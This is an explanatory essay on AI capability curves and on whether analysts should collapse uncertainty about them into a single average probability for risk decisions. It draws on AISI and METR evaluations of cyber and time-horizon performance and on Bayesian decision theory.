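# Should uncertainty about an AI capability curve be averaged away before a risk decision?

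## AI capability curves and the two levels of uncertainty about them

An AI capability curve gives the probability that an AI system succeeds at a task as a function of the effort it spends. Effort usually means tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, but it can also mean turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result) or separate attempts. Some curves, such as those from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, use the length of the task instead of effort. Analysts draw capability curves for ordinary work such as programming and for dangerous work such as breaking into a computer network. For dangerous work, a government or developer wants to know how likely an attack is to succeed before it decides whether to pay for protection.

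Nobody knows the true curve for a new system. Testing is expensive, so evaluators run a limited number of trials up to a limited budget, and several curves can fit the same results but diverge at larger budgets. An analyst can represent this uncertainty as a set of candidate curves with a probability for each. Under Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, the analyst then averages the curves, weighting each by its probability, and bases the decision on the average. Analysts of nuclear accidents have long asked whether this averaging discards information that a risk decision needs. The question has become a practical one for AI because evaluators have found how much their results depend on the budget they allow.

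### From scores to curves

Until recently, most evaluations of AI agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps) produced a single number. Evaluators gave the agent a fixed allowance of tokens and measured the share of tasks it solved. They assumed that a larger allowance would change little, which was mostly true of older models. Those models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens usually raised the cost without improving the results much.

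The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this no longer held for the models of late 2025. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study with the security firm Irregular, AISI raised the cap to 50M tokens per attempt on a set of private hacking tasks. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10M to 50M tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2M tokens to 30% at 50M, which could move it across a threshold in a risk assessment. An attacker could easily have afforded to exceed the evaluators' old caps, since an average run at 50M tokens cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

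AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) argues that a model's capability is a curve over the compute it may use, and that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is only a lower bound. Raising the token limit from 1M to 10M improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. The gain on mathematics and academic questions was about 22%, though part of that testing stopped at 5M.

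The largest effect was on the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), for example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes on narrow hacking tasks with 2.5M tokens per task. For the best models in the July study, raising the cap from 2.5M to 50M tokens increased AISI's estimate of the horizon sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

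In May 2026 the longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the 14-hour figure comes from the line its staff fitted and not from any task that a model solved. The direction of the effect is more certain, because a simple mechanism explains it. The tokens an agent needs grow nearly in proportion to the time a human needs: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30M tokens.

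### Plateau or further rise?

Not every curve keeps climbing. The technical study behind the July results, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, covered seven benchmarks and models released up to April 2026. The team built each curve in a simple way. For run *i*, let sᵢ be the best score the run ever reached and κᵢ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached it. The curve at budget *t* is then the average over all N runs:

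S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

The last factor equals 1 if the run had reached its best score by *t* and 0 otherwise. On five of the benchmarks, the team also compared evaluators' usual budget with a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Field | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1M | 10M | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64K | 5M | 11.9 |
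| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medicine | 16K | 10M | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are consistent with the 25% above, because the 25% is measured from 1M tokens and the small gains from the larger budgets already usual on those benchmarks. The gain on FrontierMath was measured on only twelve problems and varied greatly between models. HealthBench shows the clear plateau, with almost no gain from more than 600 times the tokens and all six models levelling off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying out an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak.

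McFadyen and colleagues warn that a model may perform better under another set-up even where its capability curve is flat, and their own data include an example. When they divided the same HealthBench budget among ten independent attempts and counted the best one, the share of tasks done well rose from 50% to 78%. On the narrow hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50M cap. This is a problem for anyone assessing risk, because testing stopped before the shape of the curve had settled.

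Other groups have found more flattening. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, made agents keep working past the point where they would have stopped. Accuracy tended to rise at first and then stall or fall, and in some cases it fell from the beginning. Part of the difference from AISI's results comes from scoring. AISI's curves cannot fall, because each run is scored on its best answer so far, whereas Li and colleagues started afresh at each budget and found agents failing tasks they had solved with smaller budgets. Their budgets also fit within a model's context window (the text it can take in at once), far below 50M tokens. AISI's scoring seems better suited to break-ins, since an intruder who has got in at 10M tokens does not lose that access by continuing.

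Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested larger budgets, running four agent systems for up to 100M tokens on fourteen open-ended problems. All four kept improving to the end, but by smaller and smaller steps. Past a certain budget, starting afresh improved results more than extending the session. Because the ratings compare solutions with one another, they are evidence about the shape of a capability curve but not its height. Using public benchmark data, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a plateau for models from every release period, with the peak generally moving to larger budgets over time. That analysis pools the top scorers at each budget, which need not be the same models, so it is weaker evidence about how any single system would perform with a larger budget.

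A careful analyst in late 2026 could thus expect a given dangerous capability to level off soon or to keep rising well beyond the tested range, and could cite good work for either view. The untested range is realistic, since the research group Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt on MirrorCode, its benchmark of long programming tasks.

### Chance between runs and ignorance of the curve

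An AI agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. This chance variation between runs is called sampling randomness, and it would remain even if the true curve were known. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on this task were exactly 60%, its next attempt could still succeed or fail.

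Six successes in ten runs do not establish that the true success rate is 60%. A true rate of 60% would produce exactly that result about 25% of the time, a rate of 50% about 21% of the time, and a rate of 70% about 20% of the time, so the data barely favour one over another. Evaluators repeat tasks because more runs reduce this uncertainty about the rate itself. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes a tool that tracks the credible interval, the range in which the true rate probably lies, and ends testing once that range is narrow enough. The tool requires extra data when the estimated rate is under 1%, because the purpose of such a test can be to detect a single rare success.

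However, even a thousand more runs at 50M tokens would fix only the curve's height at 50M, and its course up to 1B would still have to be extrapolated. Hard tasks are also scarce. AISI's May estimates of long time horizons relied on six tasks of eight hours or more. In its hacking study, AISI acknowledged both kinds of uncertainty. It said that success rates are inherently random and that it had too few samples to estimate the true rates precisely, so the curves and plateaus might shift with more data. Li and colleagues treat each run as a biased coin flip and point out that one run per budget makes it hard to tell where a plateau begins.

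Risk analysts met the same problem in the nuclear industry. When they presented a curve of accident probabilities, people always asked how confident they were in it. In response, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguished frequency from probability. They defined a frequency as the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and a probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge. A person can then assign probabilities to frequencies. For example, someone might give a single probability that the next toss of a coin will come up heads, and a probability distribution over the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. Averaging the distribution gives the single probability, but nobody can recover the distribution from that number. Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted analysts to present a family of curves with a probability distribution over them. They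 showed how to reduce the family to a single number, but urged caution because doing so loses much information.

### Two curves and one decision

The rest of the discussion uses a hypothetical case in which an attacker may use an AI agent against an organisation's computer network. Two capability curves fit the test results so far. They agree at 1M tokens per attempt, but beyond that curve A plateaus while curve B keeps rising. The organisation's analyst thinks A is four times as likely as B.

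| Tokens per attempt | Curve A (plateau), weight 0.8 | Curve B (keeps rising), weight 0.2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10M | 4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 100M | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| 1B | 5% | 45% | 13% |

The percentages in the two middle columns are first-order probabilities, meaning the chance of success that a given curve assigns at a given effort. Curve A, for example, assigns 5% at 100M tokens. If A is right, about one attempt in twenty at that effort would succeed, and the 5% reflects only sampling randomness.

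Each weight is a second-order probability, meaning the analyst's probability that a given curve is the right one, here 0.8 for A. It reflects the current evidence, and a few good tests at high budgets would change it. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, treats the analyst as unsure of a "definitive" number, the one the analyst would adopt as the probability of the event if someone disclosed it. At 100M tokens that number is either 5% or 25%. The gap between the two candidates is the second-order spread, which is zero at 1M tokens and 40 percentage points at 1B.

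The last column gives the predictive probability, which is the weighted average of the curves' success probabilities. At 100M tokens it is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. Neither curve passes through 9% at that budget, so the analyst is certain that the true rate is not 9%. Collapsing the uncertainty means replacing the second-order distribution (5% with probability 0.8, 25% with probability 0.2) with the single figure 9%.

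A successful attack costs the organisation 100 units. A safeguard costs 10 units and prevents the loss completely. The expected loss of a choice is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the organisation faced one attempt at 100M tokens and knew that curve A was right, its expected loss without the safeguard would be 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. If it knew that curve B was right, its expected loss would be 25 units. The safeguard's price of 10 units is between these two expected losses.

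The organisation knows neither. Suppose its analyst may send the board only one figure, such as 9%. The analyst would report the same figure for a different system that evaluators had run thousands of times at 100M tokens and found to succeed in 9% of attempts. That system would have no second possible curve, and there would be almost nothing left to learn about its success rate. Does the board need to know which case it is in to decide on the safeguard, or is the 9% enough?

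## The Bayesian case for using only the average probability

The 9% is enough for the board if the decision meets four conditions, and the example has met all four so far. A little algebra shows why. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, and suppose a failed attack causes no loss. Let pᵢ be the success probability on curve *i*, and wᵢ the analyst's weight on that curve.

1. If curve *i* is right, the expected loss is pᵢ × L + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = pᵢL.
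2. The analyst does not know which curve is right, so the expected loss is the weighted average of these amounts, Σ wᵢpᵢL.
3. L is the same in every term and can come outside the sum, which gives L × Σ wᵢpᵢ. The remaining sum is the predictive probability.

Without the safeguard, the organisation's expected loss is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 units. If the analyst knew that the success rate was 9%, the expected loss would also be 9 units (0.09 × 100). Using the safeguard means a loss of 10 units, so the organisation should not use it in either case.

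Any other set of beliefs with the same average leads to the same choice. An analyst might be 91% sure that the attack cannot succeed and 9% sure that it cannot fail. This is the widest spread possible with an average of 9%, and the expected loss is still 9. If the safeguard's price fell to 8, all three analysts would recommend buying it.

The average has to be the mean. Howard stresses this because some analysts had suggested the median, which is 5% in the example because curve A has more than half the weight. The plug-in probability, which an analyst gets by treating the best-supported curve as if it were known to be true, is also 5%. At a price of 10, using 5% instead of the mean doesn't change the decision, because the expected losses of 5 and 9 are both below the price. At a price of 7, an organisation that relied on the 5% would reject the safeguard and accept an expected loss of 9 to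 save 7.

The result also holds for decisions with many options and many possible outcomes. The philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper that dates from 1987, gives the general form. If U(a, s) is the value of act *a* when the world turns out to be in state *s*, then

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ pᵢ(s) U(a, s) = Σₛ [Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s)] U(a, s)

The left side averages over outcomes on each curve and then over curves. The right side reverses the order, and the expression in brackets is the predictive probability of *s*. Kyburg concludes that the two levels are one joint distribution over pairs of a curve and an outcome. The example has four pairs: A and success (4%), A and failure (76%), B and success (5%), and B and failure (15%). The two pairs with success total 9%.

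### Why a rational bettor would use the mean

Howard argues that a probability describes a state of information about an uncertain event. The board wants to know whether this attack will succeed, and the analyst is uncertain both because runs vary by chance and because the curve is unknown. Someone who accepts the algebra could still object that these two sources of uncertainty are too different to add up, but a single probability has to express how much the analyst knows, and both limit that knowledge. If no further information will arrive, Howard argues, logical consistency requires that probability to be the mean of the definitive number's distribution.

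The statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage based a similar conclusion on betting. Singpurwalla (2008), in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, explains that they took a probability to be personal and revealed by the odds at which someone would accept either side of a bet. A person whose odds obey the rules of probability is called coherent. Savage started from choices in general, and Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, describes the axioms he placed on a person's preferences among decisions. Anyone who satisfies these axioms is maximising expected utility under a subjective probability distribution.

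Kyburg notes that a cunning bettor could take advantage of anyone whose probability for an event differs from the weighted average. Suppose the analyst gives curve A a weight of 0.8 and curve B a weight of 0.2, but prices a ticket that pays 100 units on a successful attack at only 5, its value on curve A. The bettor buys this ticket from the analyst and sells the analyst a second ticket, which pays 20 if curve B is right, for its fair price of 4. When they learn which curve is right, the analyst buys back the first ticket at its new fair price. If the curve is A, that price is 5, and the analyst has lost 4 overall. If it is B, the analyst collects 20 on the second ticket but pays 25 for the first, and also loses 4 overall. The analyst can avoid this certain loss only by pricing the first ticket at 9, the weighted average of its values on the two curves.

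Decision theorists reach the same result through compound lotteries, in which the prize is a ticket for another lottery. In the example, one draw selects the curve and another decides whether the attack succeeds. The principle of reduction holds that a rational person values the two draws exactly as much as a single draw with a 9% chance. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) points out in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, also written in 1987, that if two rational people bet on a single event, nobody can tell from their bets which believes in two draws and which in one. Real people often prefer known odds to unknown ones, as in Daniel Ellsberg's urn examples, but Baron (2017) attributes this in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory* to a feeling that information is missing.

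The best-known statement of the result in AI research is Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985), written when the field was turning to rival theories of uncertainty. Many of these theories started from the observation that a single probability does not show how accurately anyone knows it. Glenn Shafer's, for example, distinguished uncertainty about an event from ignorance of its probability. Cheeseman replied that a decision-maker reaches exactly the same decision with a point value as with a whole density function (a distribution over the possible values). He compared this to mechanics, where a physicist can replace a complicated body with a point mass at its centre of gravity. The analogy is good, and its limits are instructive, since the centre of gravity is enough to predict where a thrown hammer will go but not how it will spin.

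### Meaningless, or only redundant?

If the weights affect the decision only through the average, one may ask whether they mean anything on their own. De Finetti insisted that every notion needs a practical test, and *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* reproduces a passage in which he calls a notion a mere word until people know how to verify statements about it. Rain tomorrow passes this test because two people can bet on it and settle up the next day, but it is less clear how they could settle a bet on a statistical hypothesis.

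In 1966 the economist Jacob Marschak put this difficulty to a group of colleagues, and he later published their replies in *Personal Probabilities of Probabilities* (Marschak, 1974). He compared most scientific laws to urns that stay sealed forever. People can bet on the next ball drawn from such an urn, but not on its contents. The bets against the careless analyst had the same weakness, because they could be settled only if someone revealed the curve.

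The psychologist Ward Edwards replied that an opinion about an urn's contents is the same kind of opinion as one about the next ball, and asked why one should not just empty the urn and count. Robert Schlaifer, a specialist in business decisions, thought the problem mattered only to an outside observer, because a decision-maker knows what a probability of success in a series of trials means whether or not anyone will carry them out. For capability curves, Edwards's answer seems stronger, because the success rate can be measured, although doing so is expensive. A laboratory that paid for a few dozen attempts at 100M tokens could probably tell a success rate of 5% from one of 25%.

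Savage's reply also applies to urns that nobody can open. Suppose a person judges a series of attempts to be exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of results depends only on the number of successes, not their order. That person's beliefs about the series then have the same mathematical form as beliefs about an unknown success rate with a distribution over it, so one can treat the unknown rate as a convenient fiction. Schwarz (2025) writes in *De Finetti's Gambit* that this way of explaining chance, which originated with de Finetti, is popular in parts of statistics and philosophy but is not widely accepted.

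Marschak also showed how to work out the weights from ordinary bets. With two known candidate rates, a person's odds on one draw are enough. If the analyst's probability for a successful attack is 9% and the candidates are 5% (curve A) and 25%, the weight on curve A must be (9 − 25)/(5 − 25) = 0.8. This works only because the candidates are already known. In general, as the statistician Thomas Ferguson wrote to Marschak, the probabilities for a single trial determine only the mean of the distribution, and learning more requires probabilities for longer series. The weights can therefore be inferred from bets, but usually not from a bet on one attack, because its odds depend only on the mean. A decision about one attack does not require the weights for the same reason.

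Pearl interpreted the weights differently. On his account, being unsure of a probability means knowing of fairly likely contingencies that would change it considerably if they turned out to be true. His example is a coin from a dishonest gambler. It has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 50%, as for an ordinary coin, but it could easily change if we learned more about the coin. In the same way, "this system's performance plateaus" is a claim about the system, and the 0.8 is an ordinary probability that the claim is true. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) puts this in modern terms: higher-order probabilities exist, but they are conditional expectations that follow entirely from the original model.

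De Finetti noticed a problem with this approach, which Pearl takes up. An analyst can produce almost any spread by choosing the contingencies cleverly. If they include a bell that rings exactly when the coin lands heads, the probability of heads becomes 0 or 1 depending on the bell, although nobody would say that the bell makes them less sure of the coin. Pearl's solution is to exclude consequences of the event, but the spread still depends on how finely the analyst describes the causes. Someone who could predict every random choice the AI agent makes would replace the 5% and 25% with a long list of certain successes and failures. The average would still be 9%, which is a good reason to base the decision on it.

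Isaac Levi objected to second-order probabilities on other grounds. He argued in 1982 that a person's degrees of belief are neither true nor false, so nobody can assign a probability to their being correct. He was disagreeing with I. J. Good and with Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who did assign such probabilities. But Levi accepted, against de Finetti and Savage, that some hypotheses about probability distributions are true or false. The claim that a system succeeds in a quarter of its attempts seems to be one of these. Where no such physical rate exists, Baron, in *Second-Order Probabilities and Belief Functions*, interprets the "true" probability as the one a person would assign after obtaining certain further information, which is close to Howard's definitive number.

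Brian Skyrms went further and argued that a correct account of belief requires higher-order probabilities, partly because they describe how beliefs should change. Two analysts can both say 9%, yet one successful attack would sharply raise the estimate of the analyst with two curves in mind and hardly change that of the analyst who had already seen thousands of runs. Kyburg agreed that people differ in this way but thought the joint distribution already expresses it, so that second-order probabilities "have nothing to contribute conceptually". His conclusion is more about notation than substance. The joint distribution includes the weights as well as the average, and an analyst who reports only the 9% leaves out the weights.

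An old objection is that uncertainty about probabilities leads to an infinite regress. If the analyst can be unsure of a probability, they can also be unsure of the weights, the probabilities for the weights, and so on. In *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011) trace the objection to David Hume and name Savage among those who raised it later. If the number of levels is finite, the same averaging resolves the problem. Suppose the analyst thinks the weight on curve B is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The expected loss is 7 in one case and 11 in the other, and the average is again 9. Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue that even an endless hierarchy can give the original claim a definite probability. In *Biased coins a model for higher-order probabilities* (2014), they support this with a model built from coin-making machines, in which the sequence of ever higher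 orders converges.

This answers the objection that the regress makes probabilities impossible to determine. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013), another paper from the 1980s, describes a practical difficulty that remains. An analyst has to stop at some level and either assign definite probabilities there or assign none. An analyst who assigns definite probabilities has to explain why they are sure of them when they were so uncertain about the level below.

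### The conditions behind the algebra

The derivation therefore makes second-order probabilities redundant only for a particular kind of decision, and gives no reason to call them meaningless. Each step helps define that kind of decision.

Taking L outside the sum in step 3 requires the loss to be linear in the event's probability, with the expected loss on each curve equal to a fixed amount multiplied by pᵢ. Mosleh and Bier pointed out in 1996 that the average of a nonlinear function of an uncertain probability generally differs from the function's value at the average probability. Suppose an intruder can do damage only by succeeding in two separate attempts. The chance of this is 0.25% on curve A and 6.25% on curve B, for a weighted average of 1.45%. Squaring the average probability of 9% gives only 0.81%.

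Expected loss from a single attack stays linear in the probability even for an organisation averse to large losses. If it would find a loss of 100 units ruinous, it can count that loss as 300, and the expected loss is then 300 times the probability. But the average probability may not be enough when such an organisation faces repeated trials. Myers (1993) shows this in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, a direct reply to Cheeseman and Kyburg. Myers simulated a program that gains a point for each success and loses one for each failure over 100 trials. With a known success rate of 50%, the scores cluster around zero. With a rate that is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, they form two clusters, around −50 and +50. The average score is zero in both cases, so someone who cares only about the average can ignore the difference. But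 if a score of −30 or below means disaster, the risk is about 0.2% with the known rate and about 50% with the uncertain one. Myers accepts that the average probability is enough for a single trial.

Step 2 assumes that the organisation makes the same choice whichever curve is right, because it will learn nothing more before acting. If a test could identify the curve first, the organisation would skip the safeguard if curve A were right and buy it if curve B were right, and the calculation would have to include both choices. Cheeseman makes this exception explicitly. Someone who knows nothing about a box that prints digits gives a probability of 0.1 that the next one is a 7, and gives the same answer after seeing 10,000 digits, 1,000 of each. But the standard deviation of that probability, which measures how far further evidence could move it, has fallen from a large value to about 0.003.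 Cheeseman says that a decision-maker who could gather more evidence needs this standard deviation as well as the probability.

A wide spread does not always mean that more can be learned before the decision, though. Pearl imagines a patient with a 10% chance of stomach cancer who refuses to answer any questions. The doctor can expect no more information, but is no surer of the 10%. If the doctor has to decide at that point, the decision can rest only on the average.

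In Kyburg's equation, the value U(a, s) depends on the act and on what happens, not on the curve, so the loss must come from outcomes rather than from the probability itself. Baron gives the example of a rule against building a bridge if the probability that it will collapse within a century is above 2%. A builder could then be liable because an investigator concludes that the probability was 3%. If the organisation had to pay a fine whenever the true success rate exceeded 10%, it would owe the fine on curve B even if no attack succeeded. A fine of more than 5 units would make the safeguard worth buying, assuming that the safeguard also removed the liability. The analyst could still calculate the expected loss, but would need to know the weight on B, which the 9% alone does not provide.

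Finally, step 2 requires the organisation to trust the weights as they stand. The objection to definite probabilities at the top level applies to these weights. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* adds that a small error at a higher level can change a decision as easily as one lower down. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues more generally that rational people are often unsure what opinions they should hold. The example leaves little room for error. The expected loss without the safeguard is 5 + 20*w*, where *w* is the weight on curve B, and it reaches the safeguard's price of 10 when *w* is 0.25. The analyst's weight is 0.2, and few people could confidently say that a handful of test runs supports 0.2 rather than 0.3.

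## How a family of curves is averaged into one

The 9% in the example is the average of two success probabilities at the same budget. Analysts sometimes combine several curves into one in other ways, and the choice of method can change the decision. Suppose the attacker can use 1B tokens instead of 100M. Curve A then gives a 5% chance of success and curve B gives 45%.

An analyst who uses only the best-fitting curve, A, reports 5%. Another might average the parameters of the fitted curves. Statistical models of success rates usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so averaging their parameters amounts to averaging log-odds, which gives about 8% with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The predictive probability is the weighted average of the probabilities themselves, which is 13%. The expected loss is then 13 units, so the organisation should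 buy the 10-unit safeguard, which it would reject if it used 5% or 8%.

### METR's time-horizon curve

The difference is easiest to see in METR's curves, which have only two parameters. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using a 50% success rate. For each model, METR fits the curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds with probability *p* is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

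Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explains the fitting in the METR note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Each model typically attempts each of about 230 tasks eight times. METR then finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most likely, giving each task less weight if it belongs to a large group of similar tasks. The published curve uses these best-fit values, so any success rate read from it is a plug-in probability.

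Suppose that β is 1 and an analyst thinks *h* is equally likely to be 1 hour or 16 hours. The natural average of *h* is the geometric mean, √(1 × 16) = 4 hours, because task lengths range from seconds to days and METR works with their logarithms.

| Task length | h = 1 hour | h = 16 hours | Averaged parameter (h = 4 hours) | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 89.2% |
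| 1 hour | 50% | 94.1% | 80% | 72.1% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 5.9% | 50% | 20% | 27.9% |
| 64 hours | 1.5% | 20% | 5.9% | 10.8% |

For a 64-hour task, the two curves give success probabilities of 1/65 and 1/5, which average 10.8%. The curve with the averaged parameter, *h* = 4, gives 5.9%. If the task were an attack, an analyst who used that curve would understate the risk by almost half. On short tasks, the same curve makes the model look more reliable than the analyst's beliefs justify. Its 80% horizon is 60 minutes, but the averaged probability falls to 80% at about 35 minutes.

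Both errors come from the S-shape of the curve. As log-odds rise, probability increases faster and faster below 50% and more and more slowly above it. Averaging over *h* therefore raises low probabilities and lowers high ones, so the averaged curve is flatter than either original. Doubling the task length from the 50% point lowers success to 33% on each original curve, but only to 39% on the averaged one. Averaging usually has this effect when the curves have similar shapes but fall at different task lengths. It may not when the shapes differ. In the attack example, the average rises more steeply than the plateauing curve A and less steeply than B.

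No single value of *h* reproduces the averaged curve if β stays at 1. For very long tasks, the curve behaves as if *h* were 8.5 hours, the ordinary mean of 1 and 16. For very short tasks, it behaves as if *h* were 1.9 hours, their harmonic mean. Each mean is therefore about right for only some tasks. A flatter curve with *h* = 4 and β = 0.7 comes closer, with an 80% horizon of 33 minutes and a 12.6% chance of success at 64 hours.

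### How uncertain real curves are

A sixteenfold range for *h* is not much wider than METR's own intervals. Its 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added this model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the width to a shortage of very long tasks, guesswork about how long humans would need for them, and models having solved most of the suite.

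Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, asks readers to take such intervals literally. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), written for METR, Kwa says the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Adding tasks helps narrow the intervals. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in early 2026, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

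METR produces these intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample of its task groups, tasks and attempts, and fits a new curve to each sample. Averaging the curves' success probabilities at each task length would give a rough predictive curve. It would only be rough because the curves all use the same formula, and because bootstrap samples show how the estimate varies with the choice of tasks, which is not quite the same as an analyst's probabilities over curves.

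Barry tested how much the choice of formula matters. One alternative gave every model the same slope, and another assumed that a model always has at least a 0.5% chance of failing, however easy the task. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 0% and 100% more slowly, or with a survival curve in which failure takes the place of death. Barry also tried methods that assume no formula, including splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) and a rolling average. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons, and many raised the 80% horizons. The estimates generally stayed inside METR's intervals, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty.

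The formula used to fit a curve can have odd effects. In one check, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes. This improved its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic formula predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% later. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Kwa notes that a two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately.

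The version with a common slope best predicted held-out data (results set aside during fitting), but several others did about as well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) later let the relation between human time and difficulty bend, with the same bend for all 26 models, and beat the common-slope version on all twelve of their measures of predictive accuracy. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model can move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

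The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Barry roughly calculates that correcting for this noise would lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40% under the current model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring about the trend, but it does not help estimate one system's chance of completing one attack.

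METR published updated measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should make the upper end of the curves less dependent on extrapolation. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it has so far, so the curve may bend again at the task lengths the update adds.

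### Averaging over tasks

A dispute in early 2026 shows how easily analysts can confuse one average with another. Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Moss gave every task its own difficulty, which rises on average with the time a human needs but varies among tasks of the same length.

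This produces two 80% horizons. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model's expected success rate on a randomly chosen task of that length is 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had calculated roughly the typical horizon and so overstated what models could do at 80% reliability by about a factor of ten.

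The marginal horizon averages over differences between tasks, using the same arithmetic as averaging over uncertain curves. Suppose we know the model's abilities exactly, but half of the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy. The model performs as if its horizon were 1 hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones. The numbers in the table above then apply unchanged. The typical 80% horizon is 60 minutes, the marginal one is 35 minutes, and both 50% horizons are 4 hours. More testing would reduce an analyst's uncertainty about *h*, but not the differences in difficulty between tasks.

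An analyst who wants the predictive probability for a randomly chosen task needs both averages. Averaging over tasks gives the success rate on each candidate curve, and the weighted average of those rates across the curves gives the predictive probability. For a particular task, such as breaking into the organisation's network, the analyst should also use whatever is known about its difficulty. A model always completes some tasks of a given length and always fails others, so the average for that length may be a poor guide to either kind.

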